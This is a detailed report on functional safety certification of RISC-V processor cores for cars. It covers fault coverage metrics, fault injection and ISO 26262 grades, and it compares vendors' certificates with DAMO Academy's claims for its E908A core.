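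This can greatly change the result of the earlier example. Suppose 30 of the core's 100 FIT are transient and 20% of the faults are harmless, as before. The tests catch 88% of the dangerous permanent faults, missing 6.7 FIT. They catch none of the dangerous transient faults, which adds another 24 FIT. The metric falls from 90.4% to 69.3%. A core that depends on a test library therefore needs other protection against transient faults, such as error-correcting memory and extra check bits on its registers, unless its figure covers only permanent faults. Texas Instruments lists the two kinds separately, which makes clear what each figure covers.

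Timing also limits these tests. Each hazard has a fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can last before it may cause harm. A full round of tests plus the time to reach a safe state must fit within this interval, because a fault can appear just after its test has run and go undetected until the next round.

Suppose a library has 100 test programs of 3,000 clock cycles each, and the core runs at 300 megahertz. Each program takes 10 microseconds, so the full set takes 1 millisecond. If the car can tolerate a fault for 50 milliseconds and needs 10 milliseconds to reach a safe state, all 100 programs must run every 40 milliseconds, which takes 2.5% of the core's time. If the car can tolerate the fault for only 20 milliseconds, they must run every 10 milliseconds, and the share rises to 10%.

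Li named three constraints on writing such tests:

- Running time: A test must not disturb the core's normal functions. Li said that each piece of test code has to stay within a few thousand cycles, because otherwise the core takes too long to respond to interrupts. In the example above, an urgent signal from a sensor might have to wait up to 10 microseconds.
- Memory: Car chips have little to spare, so the library has to be small. That limits how many instructions and cases it can try.
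- Access to devices: Reading or writing the registers of connected hardware can have effects that software cannot undo. A write might start a motor, and on some devices merely reading a register clears it. Test programs have to stay away from such registers, and the circuits behind them go untested.

Some parts of the core are hard to test even without these limits. Li gave the examples of the prediction units, which guess what the program will do next, and the prefetch units, which load instructions or data in advance. If a predictor is broken, the core makes more wrong guesses, but it discards the work based on them and still produces the right answer, so a test that checks only answers will pass. The time lost to wrong guesses could still make a brake controller miss a deadline.

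The test can miss faults on the bus, the wires that connect the core to the rest of the chip. Li said the system outside the core corrects a wrong value after it leaves, so the test reads back the right one.

Li said the goal for ASIL-B was 90% diagnostic coverage with only 10% to 20% more area, and called this a significant challenge. The library is software and takes no logic area, so the extra area presumably goes to supporting circuits, such as check bits and monitors for signals that software cannot reach. Li's employer had an interest in stressing the difficulty because it was about to launch a core with an ASIL-B version, but academic tests of RISC-V cores also show these technical difficulties.

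SiFive reports that its E6-AB core met both B targets, 90% for single-point faults and 60% for latent faults, with hardware mechanisms alone, so customers do not have to integrate test software for that part of the certification.

### Fault injection

To check whether a core catches 90% of its dangerous faults, engineers use fault injection, in which they create faults themselves, mostly in simulation, and record what happens. Road tests cannot provide this check. Xi Wenxia, a chip safety specialist whom the 央广网 article also quotes, pointed out that tests of a complete car cannot adequately reproduce the many ways a chip can fail inside.

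The simulator runs the same program on a good copy and a faulty copy of the design. *Extend IVerilog to Support Batch RTL Fault Simulation* (2025) describes one such simulator that avoids simulating the whole circuit again for every fault. At each point in the circuit, it compares the good output with the faulty one and follows the fault further only where they differ. If the difference disappears, the fault had no effect under that program. If the difference reaches an output, the engineers check whether a safety mechanism raised an alarm.

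*ITHICA* (2026) gives a small example using CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core. One signal in this core indicates that the first input of the next instruction is ready. In the experiment, this signal was forced to stay on permanently, so the core could start a multiplication before its input had arrived. The test program loads two numbers, multiplies them twice and compares the results. It detects the fault if the first multiplication uses an old value and the second uses the right one, but misses it if both make the same mistake. Whether a test detects a permanent fault can therefore depend on the timing of the program around it.

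Testing every possible fault at every moment would take too long, so engineers often test a sample. *Whose Fault Is It?* describes a method in which engineers choose a sample size, inject faults at random combinations of signal and clock cycle, and estimate the ISO 26262 metrics with a margin of error. They stop if the result is clearly good enough, rethink the safety design if it is clearly too low, and take a larger sample if the margin is too wide to decide.

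When coverage is close to the target, measuring it precisely enough requires a large sample of injected faults. Estimating a coverage of about 90% to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about 3,500 random injections, and estimating it to within a quarter of a point takes about 55,000. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* lists fault injection among the largest costs of certifying a processor. It suggests using machine learning to choose which faults to inject next, but does not test the idea.

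### Why coverage falls in the finished circuit

Engineers can inject faults at different stages of the design. They first write a core as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data moves between the core's registers and what happens to it on the way. Software then converts this code into a netlist, a list of the core's logic gates and the wires between them. One multiplication sign in the code can become thousands of gates.

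Simulating the design code is faster than simulating the netlist and can start earlier, but it offers fewer places to inject a fault. For instance, the code has a signal for the multiplier's result, and a test easily finds a fault there. The netlist also includes the gates inside the multiplier, and faults in some of them affect the result only for particular pairs of numbers. *Fault Effect Analysis on Multiple Abstraction Levels in Hardware Modeling* describes the same loss of detail in even more abstract models, where engineers can inject faults only at the edges of a block.

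Li said that coverage measured on the design code is usually more than 5 percentage points higher than coverage on the netlist, and that the gap can reach 10 points. A team that reaches 90% on its design code may therefore fail when it checks the netlist. Li advised aiming for at least 95% on the code.

If the share of faults the tests detect is 5 points lower on the netlist than on the code, the team needs 95% on the code to reach 90% on the netlist. With a gap of 8 points, it needs 98%. With a gap of 10 points, it would need 100%, which is not realistic, so it would have to improve the tests on the netlist directly.

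The example core's 88% coverage gave a safety metric of 90.4%. If the designer measured that coverage on the design code, and the netlist figure is 5 points lower, the metric drops to 86.4%. A 10-point gap lowers it to 82.4%. Both results miss the ASIL-B target, so a buyer needs to ask at which stage a supplier measured its coverage.

ISO 26262's requirements here are less clear. *Accurate and Scalable RTL-level Fault Injection Simulation for Industrial and Automotive Standards* states that the standard requires coverage figures at gate level, and that fault injection is too slow for large industrial chips. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Software-Based Self-Test Programs for Static Cell-Aware Test* notes that the standard does not explicitly specify which types of fault to inject. Two suppliers could therefore report different coverage for the same core and the same tests.

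A compromise is to simulate most of the core as design code and only the part under test as gates. *Towards Fault Simulation at Mixed Register-Transfer/Gate-Level Models* reports that this is much faster than simulating everything as gates and just as accurate.

### Published tests of RISC-V cores

Cantoro and colleagues offer the closest published comparison with Li's 90% target. They ran five freely available test libraries on RI5CY, a small 32-bit RISC-V core with a four-stage pipeline, and injected stuck-at faults into its netlist. The libraries caught between 80.1% and 82.9% of about 142,000 faults. The results varied widely across the core:

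| Part of the RI5CY core | Stuck-at faults | Share caught by the five libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 30,930 | 93.8% to 98.5% |
| Main registers | 33,324 | 82.2% to 91.3% |
| Arithmetic and logic unit | 25,754 | 78.6% to 91.4% |
| Instruction decoder | 3,422 | 73.0% to 83.5% |
| Prefetch buffer | 9,648 | 67.6% to 74.3% |
| Debug unit | 2,596 | 16.1% to 18.4% |
| Interrupt control | 92 | 10.9% to 20.7% |
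| Whole core | 141,990 | 80.1% to 82.9% |

The libraries did well on the multiplier, where a program can choose the inputs and read the result. They did worse on the prefetch buffer, which supports Li's point about such units. No instruction sets the buffer's contents directly, and a short test in one small area of memory uses only a few of the possible addresses.

To reach 90% coverage, the best of the five libraries would have to catch about 10,000 of the 24,000 faults it missed. Some of the missed faults may not matter for safety. For example, if an analyst could show that faults in the debug unit are harmless in a moving car, the best library's coverage would rise from 82.9% to about 84%. The researchers also left out the circuits that store bits, because their tools had trouble simulating faults there. A commercial supplier should be able to improve on these libraries, which were academic.

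Cantoro and colleagues then tested the libraries against more detailed faults, based on physical defects inside the gates. The libraries caught between 83.1% and 86.7% of these, slightly more than of the simple stuck-at faults, which is mildly reassuring about the simpler model. But checking one library took 204 hours with the detailed faults, compared with 29 minutes with stuck-at faults, even on this small core.

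*ERASER* (2025) reports a similar number from the design code of Sodor, a RISC-V core for teaching. Its program caught 81.07% of 1,252 stuck-at faults, and a commercial simulator gave the same result. The program was used to show that the paper's new simulator is accurate and was not a safety test library. Sodor is also a different core. None of these studies measures fault coverage on both the design code and the netlist of the same core, so Li's figure of 5 to 10 points for the gap between them rests on DAMO's own experience.

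Some of the missing coverage comes from masking, in which a fault changes a signal but later circuits hide the change. For instance, if one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is. Lubrini (2025), in *Optimization of Test Architecture in RISC-V Based System-on-Chip*, a thesis written with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, looked for the best places to observe such hidden signals in the CVA6 core. In the core's arithmetic and logic unit, choosing the places with an analysis tool raised coverage by up to 6.58% over choosing them at random. In the complete execution stage, which mixes logic with storage, the tool made almost no difference until Lubrini separated the two, after which its advantage grew to 18.83%.

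Lubrini's observation points exist in a simulation. To use them in a car, a designer would have to add circuits that check those signals while the core runs, and those circuits take up chip area. With an area limit of 10% to 20%, the designer can include only some of the points and has to select them carefully.

An assessor has to review all of this work. Li said that a functional safety product needs both its development process and the product certified, that work on one leads to changes in the other, and that the full cycle generally takes three to five years. He considered RISC-V already usable in cars at every level, from core designs and chips to complete systems and software. But he called on more suppliers to offer microcontroller cores for ASIL-B and ASIL-D, as well as much faster cores for self-driving.

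## 2020 to September 2026: the first safety-graded RISC-V cores and chips for cars

Several companies were already selling ASIL-B and ASIL-D microcontroller cores when Li called for more suppliers in September 2026. NSITEXE of Japan had advertised a RISC-V core for ASIL-D in 2021, and by August 2026 Andes of Taiwan, SiFive and China's Nuclei all had certified ones. The companies describe their grades in similar words, but a grade may apply to a company's working methods, an analysis of hardware faults or a finished core.

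A core designer hires an independent assessor, such as the Swiss testing company SGS or Germany's TÜV SÜD, because ISO publishes ISO 26262 but does not issue certificates. SiFive (2024) explains that its assessor grades systematic integrity and hardware integrity separately. The systematic grade depends on how well the company's development process prevents design mistakes, and the hardware grade depends on how well the core's safety mechanisms catch random faults.

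A core can therefore be graded D for its development process and B for its hardware. This combination is useful because a chipmaker can add more fault checks around a finished core but cannot redo its design more carefully.

### The certificates in order of date

One of the earliest certificates, from SGS-TÜV Saar, a certification body in the SGS group, covered Andes's process for developing car processors up to ASIL-D, not any particular core. Andes's president, Charlie Su, dated this approval to 2020 in eeNews Europe's *Andes claims first RISC-V CPU IP with full ISO 26262 compliance*, but Andes's announcement in MCADCafe's *Andes Technology Is First RISC V Vendor Accomplish ISO 26262 Functional Safety* is from February 2022. A process certificate is evidence that a company works carefully, but it does not show how many random faults its cores would catch.

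NSITEXE, which the car parts maker DENSO spun off in 2017, announced two processors on August 2, 2021. The first, the NS31A, is a 32-bit core with a four-stage pipeline. Its lockstep, error-correcting memory and bus checks let it meet ASIL-D without special safety circuits outside the core, according to Design & Reuse's *NSITEXE Announces a RISC-V 32bit CPU supporting ISO26262 ASIL D* (2021). NSITEXE supplied failure analyses and a safety manual, but its announcement does not mention a certificate for the core. NSITEXE developed the NS31A under ISO 9001, a general quality standard, according to the announcement.

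NSITEXE's other processor, the DR1000C, did have a certificate. Design & Reuse's *NSITEXE achieves world's first RISC-V processor with vector extension* (2021) reports that SGS-TÜV rated it "ASIL D Ready". The DR1000C takes over heavy calculations, such as processing sensor data, from a car's microcontroller, so it would work alongside a core like the E908A.

In October 2022 Andes announced that SGS-TÜV Saar had audited a complete core, the 32-bit N25F-SE, and certified it for ASIL-B, according to Design & Reuse's *Andes Announces the N25F-SE Processor, the World First RISC-V CPU IP* (2022). Andes said the core would save area and power because customers who need only ASIL-B would not need a lockstep design twice the size. DAMO's Li made the same argument four years later.

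SiFive had announced its E6-A and S7-A car cores a month before Andes received its certificate. In July 2023 one of them, the E6-AB, received an "ASIL-B Ready" certificate from SGS-TÜV. SiFive said this confirmed that the core's safety architecture can meet the ASIL B targets for single-point and latent faults. The certificate was an intermediate step, because TÜV SÜD still had to assess the development process and the core's fault detection.

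TÜV SÜD had finished assessing four SiFive cores by July 2024. All four are rated ASIL-D for systematic integrity. The E6-AB is rated ASIL-B for hardware. SiFive offers the other three, the E6-AD, the E6-AS and the 64-bit S7-AD, for ASIL-D. The E6-AS has a split-lock design and reaches ASIL-D only when its two cores run in lockstep.

Customers also receive the analyses behind the certificates. One lists how each part of the core can fail and which mechanism would catch the failure. Another covers single events that could disable several parts at once. SiFive says this saves customers from auditing its development process, although they still have to meet the conditions in the safety manual.

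Nuclei, a Shanghai company, announced its certificates in August 2023. Its NA900, a faster core with a nine-stage pipeline, met ASIL-D for both systematic and random hardware faults. Its smaller NA300D received an "ASIL D Ready" certificate from SGS, whose assessment covered only the hardware part of ISO 26262. Design & Reuse's *Nuclei, the World's First RISC-V CPU IP Vendor, Accomplishes ISO 26262 ASIL-D* (2023) names an assessor for the NA300D but not for the NA900.

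Andes added an ASIL-D core, the D45-SE, in January 2025. The core uses lockstep, and the safety firm ResilTech offers a software test library for it, according to Design & Reuse's *Andes Technology D45-SE Processor Achieves ISO 26262 ASIL-D Certification for Functional Safety* (2025). Andes launched the smaller D23-SE in September 2025. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Andes Technology Announces D23-SE* (2025) describes it as designed to meet ASIL-B and ASIL-D requirements, and SGS certified it for both grades in August 2026.

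| Date | Core | Grade | What the grade covers | Assessor | Main way of catching faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | NSITEXE NS31A | "Supports" D | The vendor's own description | None named | Lockstep |
| August 2021 | NSITEXE DR1000C | D Ready | Readiness of the product, not a full certificate | SGS-TÜV | Not stated |
| October 2022 | Andes N25F-SE | B | Finished core | SGS-TÜV Saar | Hardware without lockstep |
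| July 2023 | SiFive E6-AB | B Ready | Hardware fault metrics | SGS-TÜV | Hardware checks, no test library |
| August 2023 | Nuclei NA900 | D | Finished core | Not named | Not stated |
| August 2023 | Nuclei NA300D | D Ready | Hardware fault metrics | SGS | Not stated |
| July 2024 | SiFive E6-AB | D for process, B for hardware | Finished core | TÜV SÜD | Hardware checks |
| July 2024 | SiFive E6-AD and S7-AD | D | Finished core | TÜV SÜD | Not stated |
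| July 2024 | SiFive E6-AS | D when locked | Finished core | TÜV SÜD | Split-lock |
| January 2025 | Andes D45-SE | D | Finished core | SGS-TÜV | Lockstep |
| August 2026 | Andes D23-SE | B and D | Finished core | SGS | Split-lock |

Most of this evidence comes from the vendors. Robert Chang of SGS confirmed in Andes's announcement that the D23-SE fully complies with the requirements for both grades. But a certificate leaves out details that a buyer would want. For example, SiFive and Nuclei report that their cores met the fault targets, but do not publish the measured values or say whether those values come from the design code or the netlist. Customers presumably get those numbers in the safety documents.

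Other vendors make weaker claims. T2M, which sells processor designs for partner companies, introduced a 32-bit core called the TAE500 in July 2026. Design & Reuse's *RISC-V CPU IP Core* describes the core as "designed to support" the ASIL-B safety level but does not name an assessor.

### Cores that already offered both B and D

Andes, SiFive and Nuclei all offered both ASIL-B and ASIL-D safety grades in some form before DAMO announced the E908A and claimed to be first. Andes is the clearest example, because SGS certified a single core, the D23-SE, for both. According to Design & Reuse's *Andes Technology's D23-SE RISC-V Processor*, the core's split-lock design supports applications up to ASIL-D in lock mode and ASIL-B in split mode.

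In split mode, neither half of the core checks the other, so each has to detect its own faults. Andes lists error correction for the memory and protection for the bus, but does not explain what checks the core's logic then. A customer would need to know whether ASIL-B in split mode also requires a software test library.

SiFive licenses the two grades as separate versions of one family, the E6-AB for ASIL-B and the E6-AD for ASIL-D. TÜV SÜD had certified both by July 2024. For a chip that only needs ASIL-B, the E6-AB may be cheaper than a split-lock core because the chip contains no second core. But the chipmaker has to choose the grade before manufacturing the chip.

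For Nuclei, the evidence on ASIL-B is less direct. The NA900's 2023 certificate was for ASIL-D, and a later catalog entry, Design & Reuse's *Nuclei NA900*, describes the core as "ASIL-B/D compliant". The D certificate alone could justify that description, because a core that meets the D targets also meets the lower B targets. But if a customer removed safety circuits from the configurable NA900 to save area, the D analysis would no longer apply, and the reduced version would need its own analysis for B. Design & Reuse's *Nuclei NA300* also lists that smaller core for both grades, although Nuclei's 2023 announcement reported only a "Ready" certificate for its D version.

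These companies also claimed several world firsts, which are narrow enough that they do not necessarily conflict. Andes claimed the first certified development process and then the first fully compliant core, at ASIL-B. NSITEXE claimed the first "ASIL D Ready" processor with vector instructions, which work on many numbers at once. Nuclei claimed the first ASIL-D certificate for a finished core. But by June 2026, Nuclei was describing its NA series simply as the first RISC-V processor IP with ASIL-D certification, without mentioning that NSITEXE had received a "Ready" certificate two years before Nuclei received its own.

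### RISC-V chips in cars

Chips that use RISC-V cores in cars are harder to document. TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, reported in *Nuclei Achieves Top Auto Safety* that Nuclei claimed ten customers for its car cores, most of them for the NA900, but that only one had received its first chips from the factory.

In June 2026 Nuclei said that the car industry had widely adopted the NA900 and that customers had shipped several billion chips with its cores. That total includes chips for industrial and consumer products as well as cars, so, like XuanTie's 6 billion, it does not show how many are in vehicles.

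One of the better-documented products is the EAM2011, a microcontroller from the Chinese chipmaker ESWIN with a 32-bit RISC-V core that the company designed itself. In its prospectus, ESWIN calls it China's first car-grade microcontroller that can run small AI programs. The prospectus also says the chip is used in volume in display assemblies, wireless phone charging and battery management, according to 21世纪经济报道's *第六届RISC-V中国峰会* (2026). 钛媒体's *国产RISC-V有了新叙事* (2026) also lists seats among the uses of ESWIN's car microcontrollers.

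"Car-grade" usually means that a chip has passed tests for heat, humidity and aging, which is different from having an ASIL, and neither article mentions an ASIL for the EAM2011. Some of the chip's uses are also less demanding than braking or steering, since a driver can keep going if a phone charger stops working. Battery management can be more serious, because a battery that charges incorrectly can catch fire, but such a system contains several chips and the articles do not specify which task the EAM2011 performs. Its use in cars is therefore good evidence that a RISC-V chip can survive there and win customers, but weaker evidence that carmakers trust RISC-V with their strictest safety functions.

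ESWIN listed in Hong Kong on October 9, 2026. Its revenue from computing chips and related products grew from 375,000 yuan in 2023 to 320 million yuan in 2025, about 13% of the company's total. 钛媒体 links this business to cars and robots, but neither article gives a separate figure for cars.

He Ning, ESWIN's chief technology officer, said making the chip is only the first step into the car market. He said ESWIN's strategy is to first build up its ability to certify products, then use RISC-V's flexibility to meet new needs rather than simply replace existing processors.

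C*Core, a chipmaker in Suzhou, intends its CCRC4 microcontroller for more demanding uses, including self-driving and controllers that combine several areas of the car. The chip uses RISC-V cores called CRV6. 集微's *汽车“中国芯”如何造？* (2026) covers the conference on RISC-V car electronics in Suzhou where C*Core presented the chip on August 27, 2026. C*Core claimed that each core is more efficient than Infineon's TriCore and Arm's real-time designs. The chip also has a small AI accelerator and built-in support for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

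Zhang Tao of Atech (埃泰克), a car electronics supplier, described using the CCRC4 for body control, which includes functions such as lights and locks. He said Atech had already switched some mass-produced systems to Chinese controllers and had chosen the CCRC4 as the main controller for its next platform. It is unclear from the article whether the controllers already in production use RISC-V, so Atech may still have been preparing its RISC-V product.

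Binary Semiconductor, from Wuhan, also described its work on RISC-V car microcontrollers at the conference. Infineon unveiled a RISC-V car microcontroller, the AURIX RC1, in early November, according to *Infineon's first RISC-V automotive MCU is built for a decade-plus production run* (Liu, 2026).

### Quintauris and a common platform

A chipmaker may find it difficult to switch between cores from Andes, SiFive and Nuclei. All three companies' cores can run the basic RISC-V instructions, but many RISC-V features are optional, so two cores may differ in, for example, how they respond to interrupts or keep one program from changing another's memory. Code that adds two numbers can run on both, but the operating system may need changes and new tests.

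Bosch, Infineon, Nordic Semiconductor, NXP, Qualcomm and STMicroelectronics own competing chip businesses but share an interest in reducing these differences. In 2023 they founded Quintauris, a company based in Munich. Quintauris says it aims to enable compatible RISC-V products and provide reference architectures, which are example systems that chipmakers can build on.

Its first specification for car microcontrollers was a profile called RT-Europa, which it presented at the Embedded World trade fair in March 2025. A profile lists which of RISC-V's optional features a core must have for a certain kind of work. Because every core with the profile has those features, a software company can write its code once for all of them without checking each core.

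A profile leaves out much of the chip around the core, so in December 2025 Quintauris announced a wider RT-Europa platform. Electronic Specifier's *Quintauris releases RT-Europa, the first RISC-V real-time platform for automotive* describes the platform, which adds common rules for combining a core with the rest of a chip and for running several separate software systems on it.

Design & Reuse's *Quintauris and Nuclei Cooperate to Ensure Automotive Real-Time RISCV Readiness with RT-Europa* lists predictable memory access, interrupts, memory protection and debugging connections among the main areas the specification covers. Predictable memory access lets engineers set the firm time limits that car control needs, and memory protection keeps programs in a domain controller separate.

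Quintauris also planned to check whether products perform as expected, and it showed an early version of its automated test system at the CES trade fair in January 2026. The system is meant to let carmakers and parts suppliers compare different cores and software under the same conditions. This could be more useful than vendors' own benchmark scores, but Quintauris's announcements include no results.

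By autumn 2026 Quintauris had brought several core designers into the project, though to different degrees:

- Synopsys, an American chip-design company, had its ARC-V functional safety processors in a reference architecture by CES. Design & Reuse describes these as tested in advance on the RT-Europa platform.
- Andes had certified cores in the real-time reference architecture by September, according to Design & Reuse's *Andes Technology Honors Quintauris as 2026 Partner of the Year*.
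- SiFive had agreed to make its cores work with the reference architectures. Electronics Media's *Quintauris and SiFive Announce Partnership to Advance RISC-V Ecosystem Development* mentions controllers for driver assistance and for zones of the car as the intended uses.
- Nuclei had agreed in June to align its NA300, NA900 and NA1000 with RT-Europa, so that work was still in progress.

Microchip partnered with Quintauris in October 2026. Design & Reuse's *Quintauris and Microchip Technology join forces to grow RISC-V® adoption* reports that Quintauris would help Microchip test the performance and compliance of its RISC-V designs before production.

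Quintauris had delivered specifications, example systems and early test tools, which make a chip easier to develop but do not give it a safety grade.

Incompatibility also remained a problem in China. At the Suzhou conference, eight companies and institutes, including C*Core and Binary Semiconductor, called for cooperation on inconsistent interfaces and the high cost of adapting software. Deng Yunshu of the car software company 普华 proposed a common approach to interrupts on RISC-V microcontrollers, which RT-Europa already covers. Participants also discussed a Chinese technical standard for RISC-V car control chips, with common measures for cores and a system for testing and certifying chips. If that standard and RT-Europa set different requirements, a company selling cores in both China and Europe might have to support both.

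RISC-V International was filling some of the gaps in the instruction set. Its chief architect, Krste Asanović, said at the October summit in Shenzhen that the organization had approved an extension called SPMP, which lets an operating system control which areas of memory each program can use. He considered it especially suitable for cars because it can keep different software systems apart on one chip. Meng, DAMO's chief scientist, said at the same summit that RISC-V was going through a phase of fragmentation, in which there were many optional features and each industry wanted its own combination.

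## October 19, 2026: what DAMO Academy claimed for the E908A

Meng introduced the E908A in a keynote on October 19, the second day of the sixth RISC-V China Summit. Cars were a side topic at the event. Its chair, Tan Zhangxi, said speakers had proposed 239 talks, almost a fifth more than the year before, and AI, high-performance computing and software were the most popular subjects, according to 21世纪经济报道. Meng's talk had a similar balance in 网易's account, which gives the new core a few lines between the shipment figures and a much longer passage on servers and AI agents.

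DAMO also posted a statement on its WeChat account. 每日经济新闻's *阿里巴巴达摩院发布车规增强处理器玄铁E908A* (2026), a short item in a Chinese business daily, summarizes the post, and 第一财经 published almost the same text in the same minute. Both report DAMO's claims that the E908A is the first RISC-V processor IP to meet both the ASIL-B and ASIL-D standards, and that its single-point fault metric is above 90%, "for the first time in the industry". 钛媒体 had carried both claims two hours earlier, with less clear attribution. All these reports rely on DAMO's own announcement, so they don't independently confirm the claims.

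Two other claims are less widely reported. 网易 says the core is 20% faster than current rivals, and 21世纪经济报道 includes powertrain and chassis control among the core's uses.

The outlets also differ in how much they claim for the core. 网易 calls it the first "processor product" to reach both grades, omitting "RISC-V", so its claim would cover every car processor, including Arm's. TechNode writes only that the core "supports" the requirements of both grades, and does not call it the first. In its own post, DAMO claims more than TechNode does but less than 网易.

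### The first RISC-V core for both grades

The most direct counterexample is Andes's D23-SE, which SGS certified for both grades two months before DAMO's announcement.

SiFive had been selling to both markets for longer. When it entered the car market in 2022, it offered two families of cores, the E6-A and the X280-A, with lockstep, without lockstep or with split-lock, according to Moyer's *New SiFive CPUs Hit the Road*. A catalog entry at Design &amp; Reuse describes the E6-A series as a safety element out of context for uses up to ASIL-B and ASIL-D.

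DAMO could still be first if it meant something narrower. "Meets both standards" has at least four possible meanings for a processor core:

| What "both B and D" could mean | Earlier RISC-V core | Could the E908A be first? |
|---|---|---|
| An assessor certified one core for both grades | Andes D23-SE, August 2026 | No |
| One family has a B version and a D version | SiFive E6-AB and E6-AD, July 2024 | No |
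| The development process meets D and the hardware meets B | SiFive E6-AB, July 2024 | No |
| One core meets B mainly through software tests, and D when a second copy runs in lockstep | No clear example | Possibly |

Andes's D45-SE comes close to fitting even the last meaning, because it combines lockstep with an optional software test library. But Design & Reuse reports an ASIL-D certificate for the D45-SE, and Andes has not advertised an ASIL-B version that relies on the library.

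The plain meaning of "meets both" is that a customer can use the core in either kind of product. On that reading, DAMO's claim is wrong, because Andes and SiFive had such cores earlier. DAMO may have meant a particular combination of methods, but its statement does not mention one.

### The claim of a metric above 90%

The second claim has a similar problem. DAMO's Chinese phrase literally means "single-point safety metric", but the abbreviation SPFM beside it shows that DAMO meant the single-point fault metric of ISO 26262. The standard's target for this metric is 90% for ASIL-B and 99% for ASIL-D, so any core that meets the ASIL-D target is already well above 90%.

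Nuclei's NA900, which TechInsights describes as fully certified for ASIL-D, passed that level in 2023, and SiFive's D cores followed in 2024. The E6-AB is weaker evidence against DAMO's claim because SiFive reported only that the core's metric could reach at least 90%, and a core at exactly 90% would not be above 90%.

The 90% figure is also odd given DAMO's other claim, that the E908A meets the hardware target for ASIL-D. A core must score at least 99% on this metric to meet that target, so if the claim is true, DAMO could have advertised a higher number. The 90% figure probably describes the core in a different form.

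A September talk by Li Weili, DAMO's processor architect, suggests which one. Li described lockstep as the usual route to ASIL-D, and software tests with 90% coverage as the usual route to ASIL-B. Gasgoo's report of the talk does not mention the E908A, but Li's figure is consistent with the "above 90%" claim. Li's 90% was for diagnostic coverage rather than the single-point metric. If 20% of a core's faults are harmless and its tests catch 90% of the rest, the tests miss 8% of all faults, and the metric is 92%. A core that only just met Li's goal could therefore be described as "above 90%".

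The most likely explanation is that the E908A is one design that comes in two forms. A single core would reach ASIL-B mainly through software tests, and two copies in lockstep would reach ASIL-D. The 90% figure would apply to the single core, and DAMO's "first" would mean the first to reach that figure without a second copy or much extra circuitry. This is an inference from Li's talk and the two targets, and DAMO has not confirmed it.

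If the inference is right, the result would be respectable. The academic test libraries that Cantoro and colleagues ran all fell well short of 90% coverage, and a company that had reached it would have good reason to say so. It is harder to establish whether DAMO was the first, because its competitors rarely publish measured values.

Alternatively, DAMO may have used "ASIL-D" for its development process and "ASIL-B" for the hardware, as in the certificates for SiFive's E6-AB. That would be worse for a buyer, because a metric a little above 90% would then describe the whole product, and a chipmaker building an ASIL-D system would have to add the lockstep or other fault checks itself.

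Two further details could change what the 90% is worth:

- Stage of the design: If DAMO measured coverage on the design code, the netlist figure is probably lower. In the example above, a drop from 90% to 85% would lower the metric from 92% to 88%, below the target for B. Li had warned of this problem, so DAMO's engineers probably measured on the netlist, but DAMO has not said so.
- Type of fault: With software tests, a figure for permanent faults alone would be easier to reach than one that also covers transient faults.

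### The claim of a 20% lead in speed

The claim about speed is the hardest to check, because 网易 is the only one of these outlets to report it and doesn't identify the test or the competing products. Its numbers may also be unreliable. It says the research firm Omdia expects RISC-V shipments to grow nearly 50% a year, while 凤凰网科技 gives Omdia's forecast as nearly 30%, so at least one of the two articles is wrong.

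How much a 20% lead means depends heavily on which rival core is being compared. Nuclei alone sells two very different car cores. The NA300 has a three-stage pipeline and starts one instruction at a time, while the NA900 has nine stages and can start two. A 20% lead over the NA300 would matter little to a chipmaker considering the NA900.

It is also unclear whether DAMO compared total speed or the work done in each clock cycle. If the E908A did 20% more work per cycle than a rival but ran at 400 megahertz while the rival ran at 500, it would be 4% slower overall. The chipmaker's customer will notice only total speed, but core designers often quote results per megahertz. These are easier to compare because a core's top clock speed depends partly on the factory process.

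The safety tests also take time. A 20% lead over a rival that checks itself in hardware would shrink to 8% if the tests used 10% of the E908A's running time, or to 17% if they used 2.5%. Benchmarks normally run without such tests, so DAMO's figure probably doesn't account for them. In lockstep, the E908A wouldn't lose this time, because the second core does the checking.

DAMO has also not given a worst-case response time for the core, which matters more than average speed in a brake controller or a safety island.

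### The E908 and what DAMO added to it

网易 reports that DAMO built the E908A on the "E908 platform". The E in the name marks it as one of XuanTie's microcontroller cores, which fits the uses DAMO lists. DAMO does not seem to have published the E908's pipeline, instruction set or speed.

The most closely related core with a public description is the E907, a five-stage core from 2021. SEGGER's *XuanTie E907*, a page for users of that company's debugging tools, gives its instruction set as RV32IMA[F][D]C[P]. This means the core works on 32-bit numbers, can multiply and divide, can update a memory location in one uninterrupted step, and accepts shortened instructions that save memory. The letters in square brackets are optional features, which add two levels of precision for calculations with fractions and instructions that process several small numbers at once. The E908 may well offer something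 similar, since it is next in the series, but DAMO could have changed the design considerably.

DAMO calls the E908A "automotive-enhanced", a vaguer term than "car-grade". A chip becomes car-grade by passing physical tests, which cannot be run on a design alone. "Enhanced" presumably refers to safety features that the E908 lacks. Moyer notes that the design code of each SiFive car core differs from the ordinary version's, and that each core comes with the documents and certification customers need to certify their own chips. DAMO would have had to change the design and provide this supporting material too. The design changes might include check bits on memory and registers, a comparator for lockstep, and monitors for signals that test programs cannot reach.

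Other companies describe such additions in public. *RISC-V Technologies*, a page from ESWIN Computing, another Chinese company, covers the R520A, a 32-bit real-time core with ASIL-D certification. The page lists the core's instruction set extensions, two kinds of memory protection, a monitor for the stack (the memory area where a program keeps temporary data) and a way to record which instructions the core has executed. A chipmaker can usually learn this much about a core before signing an agreement. The page does not date the certificate, so it cannot be used to determine whether DAMO was first.

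### The proposed uses

DAMO's list of uses is typical for a core of this class. SiFive offers its E6-A series for safety islands, system control, microcontrollers and hardware security modules, which protect a car's encryption keys. SiFive's car family as a whole covers powertrain and body functions.

The uses on DAMO's list will not all need the same grade, which explains why DAMO would want one core for both grades. Some of the most dangerous failures in a car occur in powertrain and chassis functions, and TechInsights gives the drivetrain as an example of a system that needs an ASIL-D core. Many gateway and body controller functions have lower grades. A chipmaker that sells to all these markets could use the same core in each product.

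The powertrain is probably the hardest use for a version that depends on software tests. Suppose the program that controls an electric motor runs every 100 microseconds and takes up to 95 microseconds to finish. Adding a 10-microsecond test to the same cycle could make it miss its deadline. The engineers would have to split the test into smaller pieces, use a faster clock or choose lockstep.

Above all, a domain controller's core needs to keep several programs apart. ESWIN lists SPMP, the newly approved RISC-V extension for this purpose, among the R520A's features. None of the launch reports mentions memory protection in the E908A. A gateway depends even more on the hardware around the core, because separate circuits usually handle the network connections and much of the encryption.

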